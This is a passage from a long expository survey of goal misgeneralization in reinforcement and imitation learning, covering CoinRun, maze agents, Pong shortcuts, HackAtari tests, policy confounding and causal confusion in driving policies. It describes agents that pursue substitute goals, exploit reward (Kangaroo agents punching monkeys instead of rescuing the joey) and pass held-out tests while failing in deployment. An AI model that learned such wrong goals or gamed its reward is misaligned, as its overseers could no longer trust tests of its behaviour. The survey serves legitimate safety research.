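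They tested this on simulated paths in a small grid. A policy that walked to the goal's old location was classified as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. A policy that had memorised one path, and moved at random when off it, got 0.0674. A policy that always found the moved goal also got 0.9999, so only the reward distinguishes it from the first policy. The definition therefore depends on what counts as a "low" reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it never specifies how low that is. An agent that gets the coin in 59% of levels does little better than one that runs right blindly, which gets it in 55.5%, though 59% might sound fairly successful without that comparison. Langosco and colleagues also concede that the two sums quickly become impossible to compute in large environments.

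Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a little further tuning would be enough for it to do the task well. An agent that could not reach the moved coin would not meet this condition. Their definition also applies outside reinforcement learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknown variables, in which the computer asks for each unknown value before answering. When the next sum was 6 + 2, with nothing unknown, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" before answering.

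### Why perfect correlation leaves the goal undetermined

In the ordinary levels the coin is always next to the end wall, so every run that reaches one reaches the other. If V^R(π) is the average reward that policy π earns for coins, and V^R′(π) is what it would earn for reaching the end, then

V^R(π) = V^R′(π) for every policy π,

good or bad. Suppose somebody had secretly replaced the reward for coins with a reward for reaching the end. Every number that the training process received would have been the same, and so would every adjustment to the network. Another million levels of the same kind would not help, for the same reason that repainting the warehouse walls told the inspector nothing about the parcel robot. A similar ambiguity underlies a proof by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that feedback which depends only on an AI system's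 behaviour cannot guarantee that the system is honest.

Training still produces one policy or the other, so something other than the reward must determine which. Researchers call it inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute for the intended goal when the substitute is simpler to learn or provides more frequent reward. "Move right" is a very simple rule because it hardly depends on what is on the screen. But nobody derived this outcome in advance, and the explanation is more convincing for CoinRun than for the maze experiments described below, where the substitute goal is a corner that the agent has to navigate to.

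The correlation need not be perfect. In a game called Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained it with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When they reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons that showed its inventory in the corner of the screen.

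Shah and colleagues found something similar with an agent that collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. They trained it in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and so collected fewer apples than it could have. Its training had included some apples and had never rewarded a shield, so it contained information that distinguished the two goals, but that information had little effect on the score.

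### Relocated cheese and a misleading partner

In one of the maze experiments by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is always in the top right corner during training. When they then placed the cheese at random, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained other agents with the cheese scattered over larger and larger regions around the corner. This helped, but the agents kept relying on the location instead of the cheese until the region was quite large.

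In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents, whose cheese had always been somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese forks off from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It tended to reach nearby cheese but often didn't reach distant cheese. A simple statistical model based on the cheese's distances from the corner and from the fork predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time.

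The team also found 11 channels, out of 128 in a middle layer of the network, whose activations track the cheese's position. When they replaced those activations with ones from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. With activations from a maze that had the cheese in the same place, it changed in 11%. So the network represents where the cheese is and often uses that information to choose a move. An unchanged route shows that the policy failed to use the cheese in that maze, not that it never does. Conversely, a tester who always put the cheese close to the fork could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

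The agents described so far kept going to the same place or in the same direction, but Shah and colleagues tested one that kept following a companion. This agent moves through a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training, an expert bot often accompanied it and visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed the anti-expert around the obstacles, was penalised repeatedly, and scored far below a policy that moved at random.

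Here the agent's movements changed with its partner's, but its decision to follow the partner stayed the same. If we hold the partner's route fixed and change only which order is correct, the agent should give up the route after the first penalty or two, but it doesn't. It could observe the penalties, because its observations included its past rewards. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. That is also a failure, but it loses much less reward, since doing nothing or acting at random usually earns 0 or 1.

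### Adding levels that tell the goals apart

When the coin never moves, training doesn't settle which goal the agent learns, so the obvious remedy is to move the coin sometimes. Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in 2% of the training levels, and the agent went for the coin far more reliably. A commenter on the first write-up of the experiment, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), estimated that this reduced wrong-goal failures by about a factor of three, and also noticed that agents trained with more random coins died or got stuck more often. Shah and colleagues spread the training coins over only the last fifth of each level, and that was enough for their agents to find coins anywhere in a level.

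The difficulty lies in knowing what to vary. It is easy to think of moving the coin after watching an agent run past it, but a designer would have to think of it beforehand, along with everything else that happens to stay fixed in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose letting an adversary look for the levels that matter. The adversary selects levels according to the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible result. For a policy π in a level θ, with V(π; θ) as its expected reward,

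regret(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Suppose 1% of levels have the cheese away from the corner, and an agent that always goes to the corner scores 1 in ordinary levels and 0 in these. Its average score is 0.99, only 0.01 below the maximum, so training to maximize the average puts almost no pressure on it to change. But its regret is 0 in the ordinary levels and 1 in the unusual ones, so an adversary that selects levels with high regret will fill the training with unusual levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

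Two theorems make this precise, and both allow for training that stops within some tolerance ε of the best score. According to the first, if levels that distinguish the goals make up no more than a fraction ε of the training levels, then some policy within that tolerance pursues the wrong goal perfectly and does badly wherever the goals come apart. The theorem doesn't say that training will find this policy, only that a high average cannot exclude it. The second theorem is about policies whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. If the agent can see the whole level, that minimum is zero, because some policy does the best possible thing in every level. A policy within the tolerance therefore loses at most ε in any level at all, whatever mixture of levels it meets later. (This guarantees good results and leaves open what the agent has learned about its world, which is the subject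 of the theorems on robust agents.)

The second guarantee covers only the levels that the adversary can choose, and it assumes that the reward in those levels is correct. In practice the adversary is also imperfect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid games. In two of them, a version of the cheese maze and a version of Keys and Chests, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals. In the third, where the cheese usually lies on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not always enough. In the cheese maze, regret-based training taught the mouse to go for the cheese when 1% of the levels distinguished the goals, and some versions needed fewer. The most advanced version worked at every proportion tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

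That version computed the best possible score for each level exactly. A more realistic version estimates it from the highest score the agent has achieved on that level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests. The agent rarely gets a high score by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimates understated its regret in those levels, which were the ones that mattered. As a result, one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training.

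Armstrong and colleagues instead had a person choose between two possible rewards. Their algorithm used unrewarded images from levels with moved coins to find two rewards that both fitted the training data, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The person chose after seeing a picture of success under each. After this choice and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels, compared with 59.13% before. An agent that aimed at the average of the two rewards, without any human input, got it in 65.42%.

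### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line that appeared in random places in a maze, so it could not learn to seek a fixed location instead. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where the only way to the gem led through the line. In the 2021 write-up, an agent trained on a yellow gem had likewise preferred a yellow star to a red gem. These choices are mistakes if the designers wanted the agents to seek lines or gems in particular, but not if they wanted them to seek yellow things.

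In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to test whether such agents rely on colour more than shape. The results gave no simple answer, partly because the original game shrinks its images from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent receives them. This made the lines disappear about half the time and the gems about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the training levels.

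Most of these agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The likely reason is that a screen makes yellow by mixing red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either colour channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that uses the green channel can easily detect a green line but may barely detect a red one. Against a black background, the agents' preference between red and green lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was fully competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

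Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond, then tested each one in 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects. Shape usually outweighed colour. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, mostly went for crosses, although one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red things.

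Several differences could explain the disagreement. Brown and Young used a different and shallower network, and drew their objects at the resolution the network receives, so no shape was lost through shrinking. They had no yellow objects, and their red and blue ones used one colour channel each. Their ranking of shape and colour also comes from only 12 agents trained on a single object, with one random seed per agent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had shown that changing the seed can be enough to change an agent's preference. It is therefore not safe to assume that such agents generally prefer either colour or shape. An agent's preference depends on how visible each feature is to its network and, to some extent, on chance.

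### Predicting the goal from the training history

Most of Brown and Young's agents were trained on two objects, one after the other, and the first object still affected their preferences after the second stage. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage had rewarded neither. When the two objects shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger, and a preference for the new feature developed only weakly.

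Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a small model. It describes an agent by ten numbers, w, and gives an object with features φ the value φ · Sw, where the matrix S reflects how quickly the network learns each feature and how far it confuses one with another. Training on an object changes w until the object's value reaches a fixed target, 1/τ. With no other object in the maze,

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

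In a simple case, the network learns all features equally fast, confuses none of them, and has a target of 2. Training on a blue diamond from zero gives blue and diamond a value of 1 each. The agent then trains on a red diamond, which already has a value of 1 because of its shape. Red and diamond split the remaining 1 equally, so diamond rises to 1.5 and red reaches only 0.5, half of what it would have reached without the first stage. Blue stays at 1 because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

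The model fitted to all 298 agents correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 87.7% of cases, excluding near ties. Accuracy falls to 79.0% on a measure that ignores episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last training stage scored 77.3% and 71.7% on the same two measures, so the earlier stage clearly matters. The order of the stages seems to matter much less, because a version that ignored it did almost as well as the full model. These results come from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with at most two training stages.

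Tests built only around the red cross could show that the agent reliably reaches it wherever it lies, but they would miss the agent's preference for blue diamonds. The list of hypotheses to test therefore needs to include the agent's earlier goals, and testing for this preference requires a blue diamond in the maze.

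## Agents that read a substitute signal in Pong and in grid worlds

In the Atari version of Pong, the misleading correlation comes from how the opponent moves, not from where the designers placed an object, as in CoinRun. Each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and scores when the ball gets past the other's paddle. The opponent is a short program that moves its paddle toward the ball's height, so the paddle follows the ball with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore work out the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle, and in the ordinary game both methods work almost equally well.

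In an example that Delfosse and colleagues examined, a Pong agent chose its move by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the Atari screen, so the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable cue. Nobody had reported this shortcut before, although Pong is a standard test for learning agents. The agent was designed to be easy to inspect. It lists the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as distances, and chooses an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read.

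They then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. This is an invariance test because the ball flies as before and the agent needs the same moves to return it. Both the inspectable agents and ordinary neural networks fell to about the level of random play.

These agents may have failed because they had never seen a screen with only one paddle, as networks often fail on unfamiliar images. A second variant partly addresses this objection by keeping the opponent visible but holding it still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. Each object looks the same as before, but the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball during that time. An agent that watches the ball has no reason to play differently, while one that follows the opponent's paddle will wait at the height where the opponent stopped and miss the ball when it goes elsewhere.

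Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested this variant on people and on agents trained with six learning algorithms (*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*). Pong scores range from −21 to 21. These averages exclude the highest-scoring quarter and the lowest-scoring quarter of games.

| Player | Ordinary game | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
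| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five of the six algorithms went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's score hardly dropped, and the uncertainty ranges of its two scores overlap, so playing Pong doesn't inevitably teach an agent the shortcut. The form of the input also matters. Two agents trained with PPO on images that showed the objects without the background scored 12 against the stationary opponent, while the PPO agent that saw the full screen scored −15.

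Delfosse and colleagues also fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects before training. This was simple because they already knew which object to remove. The new agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible. In the ordinary game they averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 for agents that had the opponent on their list, even though a player could in principle use the opponent's position to aim past it.

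### Why an easier game can be a better test

The stationary opponent comes from HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on 33 Atari games. Blüml and colleagues made the variations by overwriting values in the game's memory, and most are meant to make the game easier. Earlier tests had usually made games harder, which makes a drop in score hard to interpret. If the ball moves twice as fast and the agent misses it, the agent may have been watching the right thing but reacted too slowly. A policy that relies on the intended features and can play the original game well should also manage an easier version, so a sharp drop in score on the easier version is much stronger evidence of a shortcut.

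In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. In one variation where all the cars are stationary, people's average score doubled from 18 to 36. IMPALA's rose slightly, but PPO's fell from 31 to 8, and the other four algorithms' scores fell from between 27 and 34 to 0 or just above it.

To check that the variations were easier, Blüml and colleagues analysed the play of 128 people on 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation of it for 15 more. Average scores rose on the variations of 13 games. The two exceptions were a variation of Bank Heist with police cars that constantly chase the player and a variation of Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze, neither of which is obviously easier. IMPALA lost more than half its score on the variations of 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms did worse.

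The human results are weaker support than this summary suggests, and Pong shows why. Blüml and colleagues measure the change in a player's score relative to random play:

change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|.

For PPO in Pong this gives −85%, and for people it gives +55%. But the people improved by only three points on a scale of 42, and the uncertainty ranges of their two scores overlap. They were still close to random play, and scored only about three points more than the PPO agent that had supposedly failed to adapt. The claim that a stationary opponent makes Pong no harder therefore rests on the rules of the game, with little support from the human scores. Human scores are also weak evidence in Boxing, where people scored about as badly as random play both before and after the player's boxer changed colour.

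People also had an advantage over the agents because they played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played, whereas the agents' networks were fixed. In some games the scoring changed. Random play earned 219 points in the original Asterix and 2,062 in the variation, so more generous scoring probably explains much of the human improvement there, from 1,358 to 20,384. Subtracting the random score does not correct for this.

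An agent's score can drop in a clearly easier version of a game even if the agent was not reading a substitute signal. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, and trained agents tend to do that instead. One variation removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw. People's scores rose from 460 to 2,431, while no algorithm averaged more than 81. The agents had learned to do what earned reward, which was not what the designers intended. They may also never have learned to climb to the joey, in which case the easier game did expose a missing skill.

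The effects of colour changes are also hard to interpret. Blüml and colleagues' PPO agents receive greyscale images, so recolouring an object changes its brightness. In River Raid, recolouring cut PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, well below the 1,476 of random play. The agent clearly relied on brightness, a nuisance feature, but it may have done so only to find the right objects, which is a different fault from relying on the wrong object.

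A drop in score also does not show which rule the agent was following. The Freeway agents failed in one variation with stationary cars, but in another with all the cars stopped ("stop all cars edge"), PPO rose from 31 to 39 and M-DQN from 34 to 40, while IMPALA fell from 33 to 11. The first result suggests that the agents depended on the cars' movement, but a simple dependence on movement does not explain both results. The Pong shortcut is better established because several kinds of evidence agree: the opponent's program, the decision tree, and what happened when the opponent vanished or stood still.

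### Why saliency maps looked reassuring

Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, had not revealed the problem in Pong. One common method blurs a small patch of the image, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this across the image. The maps that Delfosse and colleagues made for trained Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. An observer would naturally suppose that the agent watches the ball to return it and the opponent to aim past it.

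The maps correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle. But a saliency map only shows where a change would affect the output, so the observer has to guess what the network uses that part of the image for. For example, an agent could move to a height that is a weighted average of the opponent's paddle's height (90%) and the ball's height (10%). Changing either object would affect its move, so both could appear on the map, but the agent would still miss most balls once the opponent stood still.

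*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about what game-playing agents were doing. Those 11 papers contained 46 such claims, only three of which were backed by further experimental evidence. One claim, that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, seems hard to falsify with any observation.

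Atrey and colleagues proposed turning such readings into predictions and testing them by changing the game. One of their examples is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball to the top layers of bricks, and a popular explanation is that they learn to aim at tunnels. The saliency map of one trained agent was bright around the tunnel. If the explanation is right, the bright area should move with the tunnel.

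The experiment used a version of Breakout in which the position of every object can be set. Mirroring the bricks moved the tunnel to the other side, but the bright area did not follow it. The bright area also did not follow the tunnel when the ball and paddle were mirrored as well. So neither the presence of a tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle explained the original pattern.

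Interventions like mirroring the objects have an advantage over blurring, because they produce another position in the same game. A blurred patch produces a picture that the game could never show, and a network's response to it may mean little. However, the mirroring experiment measured how the saliency map changed, not where the agent sent the ball. The result counts against the idea that the agent treats all tunnels alike, but the agent could still be aiming at tunnels on the side where it usually makes them. Hiding the opponent in Pong is a more direct test, because the outcome measured is how well the agent plays. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses that experiments on the game can then test.

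### When the agent's own route carries the signal

The opponent in Pong follows the ball however the agent plays. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, describe correlations that an agent creates for itself by settling into a routine. They call this policy confounding. (A related problem arises when a policy learns by imitation, because an expert's past actions can leave misleading traces in the data.)

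Their main example is a small maze. A green or purple signal indicates which of two goals at the far end is correct. Reaching the correct goal gives a reward of +1, reaching the wrong one gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent always sees its own location but sees the signal only at the start, so it seems it must remember the colour all the way.

Early in training, the agent must remember the signal's colour, because it wanders and may reach any cell after seeing either colour. As it improves, it goes up immediately after a green signal and down after a purple one, then takes the shortest path to the goal. Once it does this every time, being on the upper path means that the signal was green. The agent can then choose every later move by location alone, and training does not penalise it for forgetting the colour.

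Suppose the two colours are equally likely. While the agent keeps to its routine, entering the green goal always earns +1, because it only gets there after a green signal. If an experimenter instead placed the agent beside the green goal without regard to the signal, entering it would earn +1 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 0. The definition of policy confounding compares these two situations. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent retains, here its location. A policy π confounds this representation if, for some state and some action a,

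R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

where R^π is the reward, or if the same kind of mismatch occurs in the probabilities of what happens next. The left side covers only states that the policy actually visits. The "do" on the right stands for an intervention: set the location directly, and consider every state that shares it, including those the policy never reaches.

The definition separates information that an agent can safely drop from information that it can drop only along familiar routes. In the maze, the original signal and the current location together determine the reward and the next location for every action, regardless of the agent's earlier route, so the agent can safely forget that route. Suau and colleagues call a representation with this property Markov. Location alone is only "π-Markov", meaning that it has the property only among the states that policy π visits. They prove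 that if fewer variables are enough along a policy's own routes than the smallest Markov representation contains, the policy has confounded the smaller representation.

An agent can also learn to rely on a variable that is irrelevant to the task. If it always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, a clock indicates its position as reliably as its coordinates do, so the agent may learn to choose its moves by the clock.

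### Pushing agents off their usual route

To test agents trained in the maze, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle, which makes the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one or the reverse. An agent that saw green and went up slips to the lower path, and if it chooses its goal by location, it will head for the purple one. Agents trained with PPO at first improved in both the ordinary maze and the icy one. Then, as they settled on one route for each colour, their scores fell in the icy maze but stayed high in the ordinary one.

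The ice alters the maze, but only to put the agent in places it could have reached anyway. Suau and colleagues illustrate the difference with an office robot that fetches coffee or makes photocopies. It normally takes a direct corridor to the coffee machine and enters the printer room only to make copies. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes through the printer room to fetch coffee and comes back with photocopies. It was familiar with the room but had never been there on the way to get coffee.

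They also checked that the maze agents had stopped using the signal. At each cell they gave the network its recent observations twice, once as recorded and once with the colour of the signal swapped, and measured how much the action probabilities differed. Before training, the swap made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps it had a strong effect in the top right of the maze, near the goals. This effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the effect at the starting cell kept growing, so the finished agent read the signal once, to choose a path, and then ignored it.

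The result depends on what the tester holds fixed. If the tester swaps the colour at the start and lets the episode run, the agent takes the other path and reaches the other goal, so it passes the sensitivity test. It fails only when the tester changes the colour but keeps the agent's location the same, because the agent now uses its route as a substitute for the signal. Strictly speaking, these two inputs are not a counterfactual pair, since the location depends on the signal. A tester who uses only counterfactual pairs will therefore miss the failure.

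Suau and colleagues built two more small environments. In one, the agent collects a key at the near end of a corridor and opens a door at the far end. It always has the key by the time it approaches the door, so it can rely on its location alone. The test starts it near the door without the key. In the other, the agent always sees its row and column, but its best route stays in the top row, so it can ignore the row. A diversion then forces it into the bottom row. This shows that policy confounding doesn't require the agent to forget anything, since it can see the row it ignores.

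PPO agents did badly off their usual routes in all three environments, but DQN agents did well. PPO learns only from what the current policy has just done, so once the agent has a routine, its training data contain little else. DQN also learns from a store of earlier experience, including steps from when the agent was still exploring. When Suau and colleagues cut the store in the maze from 100,000 steps to the most recent 10,000, DQN agents also did badly off their usual routes.

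Adding randomness helped in some cases. PPO kept its performance in the icy maze when random moves replaced 20% of its actions. Randomness was not enough in the corridor with the key, and it can be costly or unsafe in real applications.

### A change to the training signal

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found another partial remedy in a quantity that many training methods already use. Write Q(s, a) for the total future reward that the agent can expect after action a in state s, and V for the average of Q over the states that look the same to the agent and the actions it usually takes in them. The advantage is the difference,

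A = Q(s, a) − V.

Suppose the agent in the corridor is next to the door and relies only on its location. The table gives the values for moving right, towards the door, under two policies. One chooses at random between left and right, and the other makes the best move 90% of the time.

| Moving right | Q, both policies | Advantage, random policy | Advantage, 90% policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | 1 | 0.305 | 0.006 |
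| Without the key | 0 | −0.695 | −0.994 |

Even the random policy has the key 83.2% of the time when it reaches this cell, and the better policy has it more than 99.9% of the time. If training uses Q, every success raises the probability of moving right, and a failure does not lower it. If training uses the advantage, a routine success barely changes that probability, while a rare failure lowers it sharply.

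Suau shows that this holds in general:

A = (1 − p)(Q − Q̃),

where p is how often this combination of state and action occurs among all those that look the same to the agent, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. For the random policy moving right with the key, p is 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 and Q̃ is about 0.477, so the advantage is 0.584 × 0.523, or about 0.305. With unlimited data the choice between Q and A would make no difference to the average update. It matters because each update uses a limited batch of experience, in which the rare cases may be missing.

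In all three environments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well both on and off their usual routes, while those trained on Q did badly off them. This seems to conflict with the earlier results, since PPO normally uses advantages. Suau attributes this to most versions of PPO rescaling the advantages within each batch, which makes small values large again when a batch contains little but routine successes. In the corridor, agents trained with this rescaling failed the test. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q in two of the environments but made little difference in the maze. All these results come from three small grids, and Suau stresses that using the advantage does not guarantee an agent will retain the information it needs.

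The benefit may also have a second cause. In the maze, agents trained on Q settled on one path for each colour, while agents trained on advantages kept using several equally short routes. The location of the advantage-trained agents therefore never became a complete substitute for the signal, so remembering the signal was still useful.

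## Driving policies that brake because the brake light is on

The maze agents that chose their goal by location had created the misleading correlation themselves by settling into a routine. In imitation learning, the correlation comes from an expert's routine. A person or an existing program performs the task, and a network learns to predict the expert's actions from recorded sensor data. The simplest version, behavioral cloning, is ordinary supervised learning with the expert's actions as labels. It needs no reward and no trial and error, which is a considerable advantage in driving, where errors can cause crashes.

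*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, while the other sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both learn to predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to brake when the light is on. This is an example of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something correlated with the expert's action instead of what caused it.

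Suppose a policy brakes only when the car's brake light is already on. If a pedestrian steps into the road while the car is moving with the light off, the car keeps going. If the pedestrian reaches the pavement while the car is braking, the light is still on, so the car keeps braking. In both cases the policy's action stays the same when it should change.

### How an effect comes to look like a cause

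The camera image at any moment depends on the previous situation and the previous action. When a driver brakes for a pedestrian, the brake light turns on. A fraction of a second later, the pedestrian is usually still in the road, so the driver keeps braking. The light and the continued braking therefore occur together in the recordings, although the light has no effect on the driver. De Haan and colleagues call the previous situation and action a confounder, meaning a common influence that makes two things correlate.

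If somebody switched the brake light on by hand, the driver would not brake, so an intervention can distinguish the light from the real causes of braking. In the notation used to define policy confounding, a policy should therefore learn p(A | do(X)) and not just p(A | X), where A is the expert's action and X is the observation. Under some assumptions, a model that gets p(A | do(X)) right for every X has provably identified the right causes.

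The recordings alone may not be enough to identify the real causes of the expert's actions. In MountainCar, one of the test tasks, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The nuisance variable carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's action, compared with 0.377 and 0.707 bits for the two real causes. A common statistical method checks whether a variable still carries information once the previous situation and action are known. With those known, all three variables carried less than 0.03 bits, because the past largely determines the present. The method would therefore have ruled out all three as causes.

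### More information and worse driving

To test whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five tasks: MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. They compared each policy with one that used the same network and demonstrations but did not receive the previous action.

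All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When the previous action was left out of their input, their scores approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to score as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given its previous action predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the other policy but played worse.

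They also reproduce results by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies with the same architecture to drive in the video game GTA V. Only one of the policies received the car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

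Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the expert's actions, so lower is better. The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove about half as far. It also did worse on interventions and collisions, but the ranges overlap, so those differences are less certain.

### Why held-out accuracy misses the fault

Held-out recordings come from the same expert as the training recordings, so the brake light matches the driver's braking in both. This match becomes useless only when the network drives, because its own actions then control the light.

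*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. Suppose that in a recording of 100 time steps, the driver brakes for the first 60 and accelerates for the other 40. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once, when the light turns green, so it gets 98 of 99 predictions right. A policy that relies on the traffic light but misreads it 3% of the time gets about 96 right. The first policy has higher held-out accuracy, but on the road it would never move, because its own previous action is always to brake.

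One step in this recording does distinguish the two policies. If the tester counted only steps where the driver's action changed, the policy that repeats actions would score zero. Average accuracy barely reflects this failure because such steps are rare. Scoring them separately is harder when the actions are continuous, such as steering angles, which rarely change abruptly.

The same gap appears when a network learns a reward from people's preferences instead of learning actions from an expert. In *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model that ranked 96.6% of held-out pairs of robot movements correctly. A robot arm trained on that reward learned to fold up and spin, and it reached its target in 10% of trials, compared with 82.7% for an arm trained on the true reward.

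### Searching for the right causes

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose begins by training one network to act as many different policies. If the input has n features, each of which may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. For Hopper's 14 features, that makes 16,384. At each training step, the method picks a set at random, replaces the features outside it with zeros and tells the network which set it picked:

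π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G).

G is a list of ones and zeros that marks the chosen features, and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its one or zero. Changing G after training gives a different policy without retraining. One policy might use the view through the windscreen and ignore the brake light, and another might do the reverse.

Several of these policies may predict the recordings well, so choosing among them requires new evidence. One way to get it is to run the policies, ask the expert what to do in the situations where they disagree most, and favour the sets of features whose policies match the answers. As with the parcel robot, only situations in which the policies disagree can help to choose between them.

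The other way is to try the policies out. The method runs a policy for one episode, records its total reward, and fits a linear model that estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the reward. It uses the estimates to decide which set of features to try next, so it doesn't have to test all 16,384 sets.

In MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the correct causes after only tens of episodes, and the policy then scored nearly as well as one without the misleading input. Expert queries also identified the correct causes, though the final scores were somewhat lower. DAgger, the standard alternative, repeatedly asks the expert what to do in situations the learner reaches and adds the answers to the training data. It needed hundreds of queries to reach similar scores in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

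For the Atari games, another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which served as features. Trial runs then removed the harm done by the extra input in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. De Haan and colleagues checked what the method had selected in Pong by randomising the features it had rejected and regenerating the images. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the number showing the previous action changed or became unreadable.

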